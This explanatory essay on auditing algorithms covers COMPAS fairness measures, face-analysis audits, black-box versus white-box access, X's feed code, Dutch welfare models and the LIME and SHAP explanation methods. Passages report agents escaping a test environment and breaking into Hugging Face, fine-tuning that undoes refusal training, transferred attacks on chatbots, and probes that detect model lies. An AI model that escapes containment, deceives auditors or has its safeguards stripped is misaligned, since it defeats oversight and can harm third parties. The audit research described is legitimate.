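Auditors who compare many groups have even more reason to limit their queries, since simple sampling needs a separate batch for each group. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends adaptive auditing to this case and also covers providers that manipulate their models.

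### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

In the best-known outside audit, published in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS algorithm without querying it, using reoffending risk scores that a Florida county had already produced. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

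COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. The reporters counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and checked whether each person was charged with a new crime within two years. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
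| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, relied on the figures in the third row. In both groups, around six in ten people who received a higher-risk rating went on to reoffend, so the rating meant about the same thing for each. The company also objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the rate of false alarms, but the disparity remained when the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above. By that measure, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

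ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* added another measure, the likelihood ratio, which was lower for Black defendants. The reporters concluded from this that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but their own table shows the opposite: 59% of the white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. A likelihood ratio describes how much a score should change an estimate of the chance of reoffending, but that chance also depends on the group's overall reoffending rate.

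*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a more serious error. A mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the third row of the table but had little effect on the first two, so the finding about unequal errors still held.

Both sides, then, had described the same scores more or less correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why their measures conflict. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let $FPR$ be the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk, $FNR$ the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and $PPV$ the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. Out of everyone in the group, a share $p(1-FNR)$ consists of reoffenders correctly rated higher risk, and a share $(1-p)FPR$ consists of false alarms. The ratio of false alarms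 to correct alarms must equal $(1-PPV)/PPV$, and rearranging gives

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$, they can't have the same $FPR$. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a $PPV$ of 60% and an $FNR$ of 35% in both groups, the equation would give an $FPR$ of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Northpointe could not have adjusted the program to remove that difference without giving up either equal $PPV$ or equal $FNR$.

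Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Among people in each group who receive a given probability, that proportion turn out to reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

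All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of them require the data to be close to one of those cases. The result also applies to judges who estimate risk without a computer.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine which measure should take priority. Northpointe's suits a judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who will not reoffend and wants the same risk of a false alarm as anyone else. Chouldechova shows that if every higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, unequal false alarms would lead Black defendants to serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

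The base rates are also open to question. ProPublica counted new charges because nobody can observe every offence. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score that looks accurate by Northpointe's measure may be predicting police behaviour as well as the defendant's.

### Gender Shades

ProPublica had to wait two years to find out whether each prediction was right. Audits of face analysis are easier because the auditor can choose faces for which the answer is already known. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that classified faces as male or female.

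Buolamwini and Gebru could not use the standard test sets, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A product could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get an excellent overall score on these sets. They therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers sorted people into two gender categories based on names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that these categories do not cover everyone.

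The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on the higher figure is roughly six points, far too small to explain the difference. The portraits were easy to classify because they were evenly lit and the people faced the camera, so the audit gives little indication of how often the products failed on ordinary photographs.

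Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that all three companies had responded to the first audit by releasing new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

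The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that public naming pushed the three companies to act. Nobody assigned companies to the named group at random, and the follow-up did not measure how Amazon and Kairos had performed before. The companies also knew which faces the auditors had used, so some of the improvement might be specific to portraits of this kind. A fresh set of faces would have been a stronger test.

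### Recent audits of language models and feeds

Auditors now also have to deal with language models that score text, for example by rating how abusive a comment is. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a way to do this with black-box access and few queries. It compares how well a model ranks examples from two groups, using a measure called AUC: the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as an abusive comment, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The gap is

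$$\Delta_{AUC}=AUC_0-AUC_1$$

Suppose a moderation model ranks an abusive comment above a non-abusive one 90% of the time when the comments concern one group and 80% of the time when they concern another. The gap is 0.10. If the average score is the same for both groups, comparing averages, as in the lender example, would miss this gap.

The method resembles Yan and Zhang's. The auditor keeps a set of stand-in models that match the real model's answers so far, calculates the largest and smallest gaps they allow, and sends the texts most likely to narrow that range. The limits are trustworthy only if the stand-ins can imitate the real model well enough, which is harder to ensure for a large language model than for a scorecard.

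Researchers studying social media feeds can sometimes examine more than outputs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X, formerly Twitter, has published for its "For You" feed. The system collects about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each, filters some out and ranks the rest. The researchers traced each decision back from the finished feed through the code and reached 13 dead ends, where the program relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. These unreleased parts, which include X's language model, Grok, determine most of the filtering and ranking. For example, the code contains a factor of 0.75 that makes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow less prominent, but X can override that number in the live system, so outsiders still have to observe people's feeds to measure the actual effect.

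### Limits of testing from outside

Testing outputs can show that a system treats groups differently, but it rarely explains why. More queries would give a more precise measurement of the lender's gap without revealing whether unpaid debts or past prejudice caused it. Ferrara offers a partial remedy for auditors who can also see the inputs, which is to test whether the results still depend on group membership after accounting for the relevant inputs. But someone must first decide which inputs are relevant. If the auditor accepts neighbourhood as a legitimate input, the test will not detect a disadvantage that comes through neighbourhood.

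Equal approval rates are no easier to interpret than a gap. A model might add points for one characteristic common in group B and deduct points for another. If these effects cancelled out, the groups' approval rates would match, although individual applicants would still gain or lose from them.

Auditors also learn little about inputs they didn't test. Suppose a faulty rule in the lender's model affects one applicant in a thousand. A random sample of 200 applications has an 82% chance of including none of those applicants, and even a sample of 2,000 has a 14% chance. If the sample does include one, a single odd refusal among thousands of decisions will barely change the averages. Targeted tests can find such faults, but only if someone already suspects where to look.

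Audit results also go out of date because companies frequently update their systems, so Bandy calls for researchers to repeat earlier audits. An audit with 2,000 applications per group may describe a model that the lender has since replaced.

The law and the design of a service affect which systems get audited. Scraping can expose researchers to legal trouble, and Bandy suggests this is one reason social media platforms received so little attention. Thirty of the 62 studies examined Google, whose search page anyone can query, while only eight examined Facebook. None examined lending, where outsiders generally need a real person with a credit record to test a decision.

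## How much more does access to the inside reveal?

Outsiders can measure the lender's ten-point gap, but finding its cause requires inspecting the model and the records behind it. Providers resist this, so an auditor who asks for such access should know what it would reveal that more queries would not.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit, mainly because a system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. A single bad answer proves that a fault exists, but queries can't rule out faults unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the model.

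White-box access offers better ways to search for faults. In a neural network, an auditor can compute the gradient, which shows how the output would change if each input changed slightly. By repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, the auditor finds a failure much sooner than by guessing. Testers who lack the internals often run this search on a different model with public weights, then try the resulting inputs on their target. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. The advantage depends on the type of model, though. The output of the lender's 500 trees changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

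Internals can also indicate what information a model takes into account. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its replies to self-described conservatives and liberals, but a run of harmless replies doesn't rule out tailoring. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's intermediate values. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and that failure is stronger evidence against tailoring than any set of replies. The same test on a neural network at the lender could check whether the network infers an applicant's group from their neighbourhood. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because a model can hold information without using it.

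Auditors may also want to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that a model still has but does not normally display.

The most useful material for explaining the lender's gap may be outside the model. The training records could show whether loan officers had turned away reliable borrowers from group B. Casper and colleagues also suggest ways to prevent leaks. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the provider run them on the real ones. They could also work on the provider's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

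In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur, by contrast, regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They note that it works on every kind of model, exposes less of the provider's proprietary information, and measures how the system behaves. The last advantage holds only if the provider gives auditors the same answers as everyone else. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access.

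### What each resource buys

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tested this by experiment. They varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together, following seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as the size of a demographic parity gap.
2. Choose a measure of the auditor's success.
3. Build a "probe", a small neural network that turns the auditor's information into an answer.
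4. List the auditor's resources and choose several amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe on every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best result for each combination.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that do equally well.

Each curve connects combinations of queries and access that work equally well for an auditor. If a curve runs from "many queries, little access" to "few queries, much access", an auditor can trade one for the other. The method needs models whose true answers the researchers already know, so it is suited to laboratory studies. Its results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, since someone might design a better probe.

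The lowest level of access gave only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, and further levels added the hidden layers (successive sets of intermediate values), starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers measured computing power by the size of the probe.

The first task was to estimate demographic parity gaps. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, adjusting the training so that the gaps varied widely. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. They measured its accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps. For example, one estimate that is 0.03 too high and another that is 0.05 too low give a mean absolute error of 0.04.

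More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The lender's gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor gains little from seeing how the model produced them. A regulator that only wants to measure this gap should ask for more test applications before pressing for the model's weights. A realistic audit, with thousands of applications, would leave even less error for more access to remove.

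The second task was to detect altered answers. Suppose the regulator submits an applicant who scores 55, and the lender returns the result for a similar applicant who scores 65. The regulator sees "approved", which looks like any other approval. Goyal and colleagues simulated such swaps with 1,500 classifiers. For each swap, they chose a close substitute that got the opposite result by a similar margin, and the probe had to judge whether the reported answer was genuine.

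AUROC (another name for AUC) here measures how well the probe separates altered answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the predictions, its AUROC was about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of which application the model actually processed. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often be fooled.

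The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used an existing collection of conversations in which a model judged whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, 100 conversations were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 conversations without any hidden layer.

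Those figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on new kinds. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one new kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie. They may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, and many real lies involve no such instruction. An auditor who had tested the probes only on the kind of lie used in training would have trusted them far too much.

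The case for white-box access is therefore strong for detecting tampering and lies but weak for estimating group averages. The evidence is limited because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the audit's purpose.

The terms of access also matter. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than an ordinary black-box auditor would have.

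### What source code leaves out

Calls for transparency often focus on source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) sets out reasons why publishing it is often neither sufficient nor necessary.

With machine learning, the code may not contain the decision rule. The lender's training program might build 500 decision trees from a table of past loans. Reading the program wouldn't reveal the rules in those trees, because the same program would produce different trees from different loans. Publishing the finished model would reveal the rules, but an applicant still couldn't tell whether the lender had used that model on their application. A program's behaviour can also depend on the machine it runs on, the time and the other software present.

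Randomness makes verification even harder. Suppose the lender picks 100 refused applicants at random for a second review. An employee could rerun the draw until a friend's name came up. The published program would be correct, the list would look random, and nobody could reproduce the draw to check it. Some systems also adjust themselves after every decision, so a published version is out of date after the next one.

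Finding errors in a system does not always require access to its code. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed large errors in face-analysis products without seeing theirs. Kroll and colleagues want designers to build systems from the start to produce evidence for later oversight. Their first goal is procedural regularity, meaning that the provider made every decision under the same rule, fixed in advance. They argue that cryptographic tools can prove this even when the rule stays secret.

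A consistent rule can still be a bad one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often comes from society rather than from code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results. The lender could prove that it deducted the same points from everyone in a poor neighbourhood, but most of those people might still belong to group B.

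### The code behind X's feed

X has published an unusually large part of its recommendation code, so its "For You" feed is a good test of what code can reveal. Bekavac and Mayer examined the version from September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. Reading it from beginning to end would be impractical and would still miss settings that X keeps elsewhere. They started at the finished feed and worked backwards:

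1. They listed the components that X describes as active or recently changed.
2. They began with the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each component.
3. They set aside any code that the feed never reaches.
4. They traced the remaining components back to the data, settings and services that supply them.
5. They classified each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded a dead end wherever the trail left the published code.

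The reachability check in step 3 prevented some serious mistakes. X had left parts of its 2023 system in the repository, including references to 36 settings that the current code no longer defines. These look like secrets but are leftovers. One of them let posts by verified authors reach strangers even if nobody in the reader's network had liked the post or followed the author. An auditor who skipped the check might have accused X of still applying that rule.

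Bekavac and Mayer used four classes:

| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and all its values | The formula that converts a user's reputation score to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in the live system | The factor that reduces the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow |
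| III. Interface only | That the code calls an outside service, and what comes back | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

A single post can pass through several classes. One example is a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark, considered for a reader who doesn't follow that user. A visible rule discards the reply if it is more than 48 hours old. Otherwise, a ranking model outside the published code predicts 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like or a repost. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The published code contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default, so the values actually used must come from elsewhere. The system then applies the 0.75 factor for authors the reader doesn't follow, and a second factor of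 0.75 because the post is a reply. Together, these default factors reduce the score to about 56% of the weighted sum.

The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other readers. Those boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. Outsiders can't tell whether this raises the score, lowers it or makes no difference.

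Three of the 13 dead ends are in class II, six in class III and four in class IV. The dead ends include the ranking models, the live weights and the criteria for evergreen posts.

Grok accounts for several of the gaps. When X switches it on, this part of the system attaches 13 pieces of information to each post. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters are easy to read, but the release doesn't include Grok's instructions or define labels such as "spam" and "low quality", so an outsider can't check whether Grok applies these labels more harshly to some opinions than to others.

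Another label records a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no published filter or ranking step that uses it. However, the system can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed each user. This logging is off by default, and the code does not show which other systems might receive the records.

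Publishing Grok itself would solve only part of the problem, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. To reconstruct a past decision, an auditor would need the label that X stored at the time. Bekavac and Mayer therefore ask for stored labels and live settings as well as code, and they suggest that researchers request this material under the EU's Digital Services Act. Their results apply only to the release they studied, not to the rewritten system that X published in January 2026.

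### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists have obtained much fuller access to two models that Dutch cities built to detect problems with welfare claims. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate, and selected about 1,000 people a year based on their scores. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the list of inputs, the city's evaluations and finally the model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but it had accidentally left the data, without names, in the source code of a web page of charts.

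The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The reporters first compared real groups and found that parents were overrepresented among the highest scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. They then changed only parenthood in the data, making one copy in which everyone had a child and another in which nobody did. The factor fell to 1.09, so most of the disparity came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

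Similar tests showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the high-risk threshold as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above it as a single Dutch man.

These tests needed only black-box access. The reporters' advantage was realistic data, a complete list of inputs and unlimited queries. That fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that fairness audits depend more on data than on internals.

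The documents and training data revealed facts that no number of queries would have. Rotterdam's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. Age was the model's most important input, and young people got higher scores, but the training data included just 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. The code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

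Rotterdam said other internal checks had found bias it could not remove. The city suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors criticised the risk of bias and found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Even with this access, the reporters did not learn which people in the training data had actually broken the rules, because Rotterdam did not disclose it. Without that information, they could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than men, or whether a group's higher scores reflected more violations.

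Amsterdam was more open about results. Its model, called Smart Check, used 15 inputs to decide which welfare applications deserved a closer look, and its designers chose a type of model that people can interpret. They left out gender and ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports obtained error counts from a test in which investigators rechecked the applications that the first version had flagged:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
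|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The same conflict arose over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

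The city then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the test data, the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged applicants became almost equal.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam tried the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The city abandoned the project that November, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists it as "out of use".

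Amsterdam's staff had full access to a model they could read and had tested it at length, but they still needed a live trial to discover how it would treat new applicants. Regulators therefore have reason to insist on results from actual use as well as access before launch.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving the reporters individual records. The city ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic splits, so they had to trust its figures. The reporters found no sign of manipulation, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove some of the need to trust the city.

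### Audits by the provider's own staff

A provider's employees can examine everything, and they can do so before a system harms anyone. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for such internal audits. At the lender it would have five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the model is for, whom it could harm and which of the lender's stated principles apply.
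2. **Mapping.** They identify who built each part, interview those people and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documentation, including a datasheet on the origin of the loan records and a "model card" on the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, they may require the developers to write it.
4. **Testing.** They try applications that are likely to cause failures, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
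5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the lender's principles and agree on repairs with the developers, or recommend cancelling the project. A permanent file records the main decisions and the evidence for them.

The interviews matter because reasonable decisions can add up to a bad system. One team might choose old loan records because they are complete, and another might set the threshold at 60 to limit losses. Neither team would necessarily notice that the two choices together shut out group B.

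Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. An audit finds that it could fail to work for people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and the developers can retrain the model or make the feature optional. The other product predicts child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. In this case, the audit might end the project. Since both cases are hypothetical, they provide no evidence that a real company would accept an audit's recommendation to do so.

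Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, which is an obvious weakness. Raji and colleagues admit that this makes independence difficult and that an audit can turn into "reputation management". They advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and their employer's, but that does little to protect an auditor whose manager wants to launch quickly. They also note that in industries such as aviation and finance, internal audits are only one part of a larger system of checks.

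The provider also sets the standard, because the procedure measures a system against the organisation's own principles. Critics have called such principles vague. If the lender has promised only to "lend responsibly", its auditors could record the ten-point gap and still find that the model complies. Raji and colleagues hope that outsiders will use the documents from internal audits, but the lender could keep them to itself unless a regulator had the power to demand them.

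## How do methods for explaining a single decision work?

An audit of 10,000 decisions can show that a lender favours group A, but not what counted against a particular refused applicant. For that, lenders use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes the usual practice in credit, where the institution fits whichever model predicts best, generally an ensemble of trees, and then explains it with a method such as LIME or SHAP. Both methods produce feature attributions, which are numbers representing each input's share in the output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision.

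Suppose the fictional lender refuses an applicant who scores 40 points, 20 short of the 60 needed. The applicant earns €24,000 a year and has two missed payments on record. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the model uses only income and credit history. The lender can work out what score it would expect if it knew only part of the application:

| What the lender knows about the applicant | Expected score |
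|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| Income | 52 |
| Credit history | 56 |
| Both | 40 |

The average over all applicants is 62, and the average over applicants with this income is 52. These four numbers are enough to calculate both kinds of attribution.

### LIME

The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed the method on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave simply around a single case. It has four steps:

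1. Make variants of the case by keeping some of its details and removing others. For a text this means deleting words, and for a photograph, greying out patches.
2. Get the model's output for each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that the closest variants count most, and limit it to a handful of inputs.

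The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the lender's model, $g$ is a candidate linear model, $z$ is a variant of the application $x$, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which details the variant keeps. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. $\Omega$ is a penalty that rules out any $g$ with too many inputs.

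With two inputs there are only four variants, one for each row of the table. If the weight halves with each detail removed, their weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best-fitting linear model starts at 64.7 points and subtracts 14 for the applicant's income and 10 for their history. It gives this applicant 40.7 points rather than 40, because a linear model can't reproduce all four scores exactly. If the weight instead fell to a tenth with each detail removed, the explanation would be −15.5 for income and −11.5 for history. Neither pair is a mistake, because each is the best fit for a different definition of "nearby", which somebody has to set by choosing $\sigma$.

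A test by Ribeiro and colleagues shows why developers find LIME useful. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that developers could not have detected from its accuracy alone.

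With 5,000 variants, the method took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction by a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes. The method works badly when the model's output is far from linear even close to the case being explained. It can also attribute a decision only to the pieces it removes, so if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out patches won't reveal that. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the variants, so that users can tell when to distrust an explanation.

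### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, it divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, 40 − 62 = −22 points, among the inputs. The lender reveals the inputs one at a time and notes how much each one moves the expected score. Because these amounts depend on the order, the lender tries every order and averages the results for each input.

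| Order | Effect of income | Effect of history |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 52 − 62 = −10 | 40 − 52 = −12 |
| History, then income | 40 − 56 = −16 | 56 − 62 = −6 |
| Average | **−13** | **−9** |

Income gets −13 and history −9, and together they account for all 22 points. For a model with $d$ inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

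where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any set of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the effect of adding input $i$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Why average over orders, rather than use some other rule? Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out four conditions, or axioms, that Shapley values satisfy:

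- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always have the same effect get the same value.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the expected score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two parts, each input's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four axioms, and the refused applicant's numbers illustrate the proof. Knowing the income lowers the expected score by 10 points, knowing the history lowers it by 6, and knowing both lowers it by 6 more than the sum of these separate effects. The dummy axiom assigns the 10 points entirely to income and the separate 6 entirely to history. Symmetry and efficiency split the joint 6 into 3 points each. Additivity then gives −10 − 3 = −13 for income and −6 − 3 = −9 for history. Any set of expected scores breaks down in this way, so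 the axioms always determine a single answer.

The equal split of the joint loss is a convention, and an applicant who reads "income −13, history −9" can't tell that the model subtracts extra points for the combination. But most people seem to find the split natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 people that a patient's risk of a disease had risen from 20 to 80 because they had both a fever and a cough. When asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, participants most often chose 30 each, as the Shapley formula does.

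*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all give explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input. They then proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values combine local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness means that an absent input gets no credit. Consistency means that an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same with every combination of the other inputs.

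An older method for trees violates consistency. It credits each input with the change in the expected output at the point where the tree splits on it, so it uses only one order of the inputs. Suppose one tree assigns a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, and splits on fever first. A second tree assigns the same risks plus 10 for any patient with a cough, and splits on cough first. Cough matters more in the second tree, yet for a patient with both symptoms the old method's credit for cough falls from 40 to 25, while cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

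LIME's explanation of the refused applicant lacked local accuracy, since it added up to 40.7 points. Lundberg and Lee showed that other weights in step 3 would repair this. Their version, Kernel SHAP, uses

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of details that a variant keeps. The weight is infinite for the variants that keep everything or nothing, which forces the linear model to match the scores of 40 and 62 exactly. With ten inputs, a variant that keeps just one of them counts 70 times as much as a variant that keeps five. That is quite unlike LIME, where the weight only declines with distance. Applied to the four scores in the table, these weights produce −13 and −9.

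### What it means not to know an input

The formula depends on the expected score when some inputs are unknown, and researchers calculate this expected score in different ways. The conditional version averages over real applicants who share the known inputs, as in the lender's table. The interventional version keeps the applicant's known inputs and fills in the others with values from people drawn at random from the whole pool. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but inputs are rarely independent in lending.

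Suppose a model scores people on neighbourhood alone. An applicant from group B lives in a neighbourhood that scores 50, the average score is 62, and the average for group B is 58. In the interventional version, neighbourhood gets −12 and group membership gets 0. In the conditional version, neighbourhood gets −10 and group membership gets −2, because knowing the group lowers the expected score even though the model never uses it. A lender that wants to show its model ignores group membership will cite the interventional values, but an auditor looking for proxies learns more from the conditional ones. The interventional version also requires scoring some people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

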